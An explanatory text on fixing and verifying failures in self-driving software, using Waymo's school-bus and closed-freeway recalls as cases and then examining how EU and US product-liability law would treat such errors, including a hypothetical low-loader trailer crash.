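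Similar cases help engineers tell whether a failure comes from missing data, a training error or poor generalisation. If the failures all involve one design of bus, for example, engineers can check whether the training data include that design and how annotators labelled it. They should still check each case separately, because the same behaviour can have several causes.

### Why retraining on the failed cases may not be enough

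Suppose investigators have 12 recordings of cars passing school buses. The quickest repair is to add them to the training data, labelled with the correct answer, and train until the network gets all 12 right. A large network can do this by memorising them. If most of the recordings come from one city, it may also learn a shortcut, such as waiting only for buses with that city's arrangement of lights. The network would then pass every test built from the original failures, but the car would still drive past a bus from another manufacturer.

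Engineers can test the repair on failures they kept out of training, but a handful is too few. If they hold back four recordings, a network that handles only 80% of such encounters correctly has a 41% chance of getting all four right. By the rule of three, they need about 300 new, independent encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Most of these will have to come from the fleet's records, staged scenes and simulation.

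The test cases should vary the cause that the investigation found. If the software wrongly predicts that stationary vehicles are about to leave, the tests should include ambulances, delivery vans and city buses as well as school buses.

Some repairs need no retraining. For example, a programmer can add a rule that the car must stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. The rule works even in places that no recording covers, but only if the software recognises the bus and its signals.

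### Testing for regressions

A regression is a failure that an update causes in something that used to work. A network uses the same weights for many kinds of case, so training it to respond to school buses may also change how it responds to fire engines. Engineers can look for regressions by running the old and new versions on the same cases. The counts below are invented.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
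|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 99,200 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 350 | 150 |

The update reduces the number of errors from 500 to 450 but breaks 300 cases that used to work. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, since retraining with a different random seed also changes some answers. Engineers can measure that variation by retraining the old version without the repair. If 60 of the 300 cases involve fire engines, the update has probably introduced a systematic error, and the company should not release it.

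A recording can test the new version only until that version acts differently from the one that made the recording. The rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. For example, if the car now waits behind a bus instead of passing it, only a simulator or a test track can show how the traffic behind it might react.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's school-bus failures began with a regression, according to the company's filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,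 and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, identified the behaviour and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

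The filing describes what the cars did and how the software changed, but it doesn't identify a network or a dataset. The change to a prediction method could mean a retrained network, a different training objective or new hand-written code. The remedy stops the system from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but doesn't say whether it corrected the predictions. If it didn't, then in other situations the cars might still wrongly determine that they are blocking someone.

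The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, kept recording violations. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had told the district that its updates were in place. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* dates Waymo's assurance to 5 November and the district's complaint to 20 November. The correction did not reach the last cars until 17 November, so some of the five violations may have involved cars still without it. Finding out would require knowing which software version each car was running at the time.

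Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December 2025 the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations after the test. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations.

One case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. But correcting the car's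 priorities could not be expected to prevent a person from giving a wrong answer, so the repair for this case has to include what remote staff can see and how they decide.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that Waymo's explanation covers all the earlier cases either. Koopman points out that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, while the filing describes cars that were stopping or had stopped. This serious objection suggests that there was more than one fault. Koopman also speculates that Waymo had switched to a system that learns the whole driving task, and that such systems are hard to correct in rare cases. The filing neither supports nor rules this out. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs, but the filing shows that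 the recall covered the same update.

Waymo and the district also disagreed about containment. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations and pointed to its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians.

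Koopman compares the 24 violations with Waymo's 200 or so cars in Austin and concludes that human drivers do much better, but this is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus. The district's other evidence is more convincing. About 98% of people ticketed for passing a school bus that semester did not receive a second ticket, whereas Waymo's cars share software and kept repeating the violation. As long as nobody knew why the violations continued, the case for keeping the cars away from school buses was stronger than the case against. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions than the district's, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, which would have lost Waymo less business.

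In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

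The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most came after it, because the period after it may be much longer than the two months before it. For example, if there were 12 incidents in the eight school weeks before the remedy and 15 in the next 20, the weekly rate would have halved, although cars would still be passing school buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has also had to recall its cars twice for driving into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the October and November counts from the documents for the second recall.

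| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
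| 16 to 29 June | A software remedy reaches all driverless cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight times |
| 9 November | Cars enter closed lanes three more times |
| Mid-November | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops using freeways nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall, with the remedy still in development |

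Waymo attributed the May entries to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that does not recognise a row of cones needs better perception, while one that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid a slow truck needs different priorities. The June remedy addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger whichever fault put them there. As with the school buses, Waymo named no network or dataset in the filing.

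The new entries could mean that the June remedy was incomplete, that a different fault leads to the same behaviour, or that a later update undid part of the repair. The public accounts don't show which. Waymo says only that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in unusual circumstances.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. One car had also driven onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. But 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if almost one entry in four led to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11.

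The June recall filing lists 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway travel. For the November recall, Rivers and Hale (2026) give 4,488 in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 for November, but that report probably repeats the June figure.

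The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns hand signals from police and other emergency workers at intersections. Claims Journal reports that a collision occurred after a car had followed an officer's directions and something had then briefly hidden the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall by 6 November.

### How long to watch a repair

A week without failures after an update is weak evidence of a repair if failures were already rare. As with rare cases missing from a dataset, if engineers would expect *m* independent failures during the watch period without a repair, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻ᵐ. If there were six failures a month before the repair, engineers would expect about three in two weeks, so there is a 5% chance of seeing none in that time even if nothing has changed. A partial repair is much harder to rule out. The last column gives the failure-free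 period that such a weak repair would have only a 5% chance of producing.

| Share of failures the repair removes | Expected in two weeks | Chance of two clean weeks | Clean period needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5% | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 1.5 | 22% | 1 month |
| 90% | 0.3 | 74% | 5 months |
| 99% | 0.03 | 97% | 50 months |

Two weeks without a failure are therefore reasonable evidence that the repair had some effect, but very weak evidence that it removed the fault. To confirm a nearly complete repair in a reasonable time, engineers need tests that produce the triggering condition far more often than ordinary driving does.

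The failure rate before the repair is uncertain too. Engineers may know only that six failures happened in the four weeks before the repair and none in the two weeks after. If the failure rate had not changed, each failure would have had a four-in-six chance of falling in the first four weeks, so the chance that all six did is (4/6)⁶, or about 9%. Companies also tend to start a repair after an unusually bad month, and the following weeks would often have fewer failures even without one.

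Failures that come in clusters need to be monitored for longer after a repair. The 13 freeway entries in April and May happened on only three days, perhaps because several cars met the same closure. If such days come twice a month on average and involve four cars each, the chance of a month with no entries, even without a repair, is the chance of having no such days, which is e⁻², or about 14%. Treating the eight monthly entries as independent would wrongly put that chance at 0.03%.

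The period for which the second recall counts entries began about 14 weeks after Waymo returned to freeways. Public accounts don't show whether any entries happened during those weeks or how quickly Waymo increased its freeway driving. If the cars drove few miles past roadworks that summer, an absence of entries would have been weak evidence that the repair worked.

Calendar time is an especially poor measure for school buses. If only four of the ten weekdays in a fortnight are school days, the expected number of failures falls from 3 to 1.2, and the chance of a fortnight without failures rises to 30%. During a school holiday the expected number is close to zero, so the absence of failures is almost no evidence that the repair worked. An operator can also reduce the number of failures without repairing anything by keeping its cars away from schools at pick-up time, while a growing fleet increases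 the number.

Engineers can avoid these problems by counting encounters instead of weeks. If cars passed 12 of the 6,000 stopped school buses they met before the repair, the failure rate was one in 500. If the repair did not change that rate, the cars would have about a 5% chance of meeting 1,500 stopped buses without passing one, whether that took a week or a whole term. Only encounters by cars with the repaired software count, and any later change to that software may require a new test.

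Waymo said it had received no citations since March, a period of more than seven months that included the summer holiday. Austin alone had recorded five more violations between the district's count of 19 and mid-January, so that long without a citation would be good evidence of improvement if the cars met school buses as often as before. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and an authority acts on it. To find violations that were not cited, Waymo would have to search its own recordings, with people checking a sample for buses that the software did not recognise.

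## Deciding whether an error is a defect in law

An engineer judges a system against its written requirements, but a court deciding on compensation applies a legal standard. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A wrong output may be evidence of a defect but does not prove one.

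### Why a wrong output is not enough

In software engineering, a program is correct if it meets its specification. Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, shows that correct software can still be legally defective, because the specification may be unsafe. For example, a detector built to find only people on foot meets its specification when it ignores a wheelchair user, but it is unsafe. Incorrect software may also be free of legal defects, because product liability concerns safety. A navigation program that chooses a slow route is a poor product, but not a legally defective one.

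An error that affects safety may still not be a defect in law. Nobody can test a network on every possible input, and Lerch argues that the public cannot reasonably expect perfect answers to problems that software can only solve approximately. The maker must still test the product to a reasonable extent, and must not sell it if it cannot be made safe enough.

German courts interpret "the safety a person is entitled to expect", which some lawyers call an empty formula, by weighing the size of a danger against the cost of avoiding it. Lawyers call this a risk-utility test. Lerch suggests that hand-written rules may face a stricter standard than trained networks, since programmers can be expected to get a rule right. Makers could then lower the standard they face by choosing the less predictable technology. A court can prevent that by treating the choice of a network as part of the design and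 asking whether a hand-written rule would have avoided the accident at a reasonable cost.

Lawyers also disagree about which type of defect a software error is. A design defect affects every copy of a product, and courts judge it by weighing risks and costs. A manufacturing defect is a harmful departure from the maker's own plans, and the claimant only has to prove the departure. Lerch reports that the German law professor Gerhard Wagner limits manufacturing defects in software to faulty delivery of individual copies, because an error in the code affects every copy. Lerch replies that software that departs from its specification could have a manufacturing defect, because a specification resembles a blueprint. However, Lerch assumes for the rest of the article that courts will see a design defect.

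The classification could matter a great deal for a trained network. If a maker specifies that its detector must find 95% of stop signs, but it finds only 80% because of mislabelled data, a claimant could win under Lerch's argument without discussing what better labels would have cost. Wagner's view is simpler to apply, because all the cars share the same weights.

### The new Product Liability Directive

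The Directive covers products placed on the EU market or first put into service from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December".) The Directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the hazard. Retraining a network could meet this test, but a routine update the maker had planned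 for probably would not.

A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, any recall, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as an emergency braking system is, the court must also consider any failure to do so.

Courts normally assess safety as of the date of sale, but if the maker keeps control of the product, they assess it as of the date that control ends. The ability to supply updates counts as control. A car maker that can update its cars remotely therefore cannot escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the car safe.

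Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and the evidence is usually on the maker's computers. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. This matters for networks, because a file of several billion weights would tell a claimant nothing. The Directive also sets out presumptions that help claimants:

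| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

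The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most important for deep learning, because a claimant may be able to show that a car probably should have stopped, but not why its network failed. It is also the hardest to predict, since the Directive does not define "excessively difficult". Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

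### Which losses count

Under the Directive, people but not companies can claim compensation for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss of data not used professionally. Damage to the defective product and to property used only for work is excluded. Compensation also covers financial losses that result from the three covered kinds of damage, such as wages lost after an injury.

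It does not cover pure financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. It would therefore not cover Zillow's losses on houses, Unity's lost advertising revenue, or savings that somebody lost by following a chatbot's false investment advice. This would be true even if Zillow and Unity had bought badly defective models from a supplier. A student handcuffed at gunpoint after a false weapon alarm would have to show an injury or a recognised psychological condition, because fright alone is not enough. These people and companies may still have a claim under a contract or national negligence rules, but they would generally have to prove that somebody broke a promise or was careless.

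### Progress in the member states

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Slovakia has since finished, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe. In November, Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills.

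Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

A directive generally does not bind private parties until a state has written it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a person injured by a new car may have to rely on the old national rules, although courts must interpret those in line with the Directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would avoid this problem by applying retroactively if parliament adopts it after the deadline.

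National laws may also differ in content. The Directive mostly forbids stricter or looser national rules, but Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### Data quality under the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive applies after someone has suffered damage. The EU's AI Act instead regulates how developers build systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers judge whether the data meet these standards against the system's intended purpose, including the people and places it is meant for.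 They must also manage labelling and cleaning properly, identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

These duties do not require perfect data. The audits of ImageNet described earlier found errors in 6% to 16% of the labels, so requiring error-free data would rule out almost any large dataset. But if a system is meant to work at night, a developer with hardly any night images would struggle to call the data representative. Compliance doesn't guarantee a safe system, since a network can learn a shortcut from data that meet every requirement.

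The duties do not apply yet because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission can limit the duties for some of these products if their own safety laws protect people equally well.

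Article 10 will not apply directly to cars, which Taylor Wessing (2025) expected to remain mainly under the industry's own rules. The European Union requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system could eventually argue that poor training data broke a mandatory safety rule, which would create a presumption of defect, but someone hit by a car could not base this argument on Article 10 itself.

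### Two separate questions in the United States

In the United States, state law mainly governs compensation for injuries from defective products, and the test for a design defect varies by state. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states also consider how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. California allows either a consumer-expectations test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. US product liability law also generally excludes pure financial loss, so buyers have to rely on their contracts to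 recover it.

Federal vehicle-safety law, which deals with recalls rather than compensation, requires makers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use can establish a defect, and that the government need not identify the engineering cause. Whether the number is significant depends partly on how important the part is for safety and how often comparable parts fail.

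This test suits deep learning, because a regulator can act on a pattern of failures without knowing whether missing data, a training error or poor generalisation caused it. The regulator also does not have to wait for an injury. Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, involved no known collisions. An injured person, however, cannot rely on a recall alone and must still prove that the defect caused the injury.

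### The trailer the software missed

Suppose a manufacturer sells 200,000 cars in the EU in 2027 that drive themselves on main roads, with nobody required to watch. In daylight, one of them approaches an empty low-loader trailer that is blocking the lane. The trailer's bed is so close to the ground that, from the side, it looks like part of the road. The network does not detect it, and the crash injures a passenger. The training data contained three images of such trailers.

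The passenger's lawyer would begin with the safety people can expect. Low-loaders are legal and use main roads, and a person who buys a self-driving car does not expect it to drive into a large object in daylight. The lawyer would call the crash an obvious malfunction and ask the court to presume a defect. The maker would answer that nothing malfunctioned, because every component worked as designed. Engineers make that distinction in ISO 21448, but the Directive does not define "malfunction", and a judge may well give the word its ordinary meaning.

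The maker would then argue that no detector finds everything, that these trailers are very rare, and that its cars crash less often than cars driven by people. It might also blame the haulier who blocked the road, but under the Directive a third party's conduct does not reduce the maker's liability to the passenger.

#### Was a better design feasible?

Suppose each car in a fleet of 200,000 meets a low-loader in its path once in 20 years, the network misses 1% of them, and one miss in ten injures somebody. The fleet has 10,000 such encounters, 100 misses and 10 injuries a year. If an average injury costs €300,000, the annual harm is €3 million. The maker could film more of these trailers and retrain the network for €2 million, so the repair would pay for itself within a year.

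If the maker had sold only 2,000 cars, the annual harm would be €30,000, or €300,000 over ten years, and the same repair would seem too expensive. A court that weighs costs against benefits in this way would give the customers of small makers less protection, even though each passenger runs the same risk whatever the size of the fleet. The passenger's lawyer could avoid this problem by proposing cheaper measures, such as a radar check or a rule that keeps the car off roads where low-loaders are common. The maker would have to show that these measures would cause other dangers, such as sudden braking for harmless objects.

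#### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The maker's other main argument is the state-of-the-art defence. A maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant. For a car that still receives updates, the state of knowledge is assessed over the whole period of the maker's control, so the defence is much weaker once the first reports of missed trailers arrive.

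The defence concerns what could be discovered, even if the test needed to discover it is expensive. The passenger's lawyer would argue that engineers have long known that networks miss rare objects, and that counting the trailer types in the training data would have shown the gap. The maker could respond that an operating domain contains countless rare objects and that nobody could have known this network would miss this one, but that is the weaker argument. The maker would have a stronger case if the failure arose from an interaction that no known method could reveal.

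The availability of the defence also depends on the country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for products of genetic engineering. In a 1995 case about an exploding mineral-water bottle, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to manufacturing defects. A maker could therefore also lose this defence if a court accepted Lerch's comparison between specifications and blueprints.

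#### Safer than whom?

The outcome may depend on what the court compares the car with. Suppose an attentive driver would miss one low-loader in 5,000. The network misses one in 100, which is 50 times as many, even though the cars have far fewer crashes overall.

Legal scholars disagree about which of these facts should decide the case. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) would hold an automated car to the standard of a reasonable human driver in the situation where the crash happened, so good average performance would not excuse the maker. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geistfeld (2017) takes a different view. If the system worked as designed, he would judge it mainly by the performance of the whole fleet, as shown by testing before sale. Wagner (2017), in *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme*, also prefers to judge the system as a whole, because software and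 people make different mistakes.

Comparing fleets would protect makers whose cars are safer overall. A maker liable for every crash that a human would have avoided could owe large sums for a product that saves lives, and might withdraw it. But, as with Waymo's crash record, a good average can hide a correctable weakness like this one. Comparison with human drivers is therefore useful evidence, but it should not limit how much safety the law requires. A court could reasonably expect a maker to fit a cheap sensor that detects trailers people cannot see at night.

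Another company's system may show what is feasible. If a competitor's car detects low-loaders with similar sensors at a similar price, the maker can hardly say that detecting them was impossible. But the Directive does not allow a court to find a product defective solely because a better one exists. Without that rule, every maker except the one with the best system could be liable for crashes that the best system would have avoided.

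The most damaging comparison may be with an earlier version of the car's own software. If that version detected low-loaders and an update removed the ability, the hardware could do the task, and the maker would have to argue that the update prevented more serious failures and that no version could have done both. A later version that detects low-loaders is weaker evidence, because the rule about better products also covers updates. But if the maker had the new version ready and delayed sending it to the passenger's car, the lack of that update could itself make the maker liable.

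In the United States, a state court would probably examine the same alternative designs. NHTSA would look for further misses across the fleet and could seek a recall even if the passenger had lost in court.
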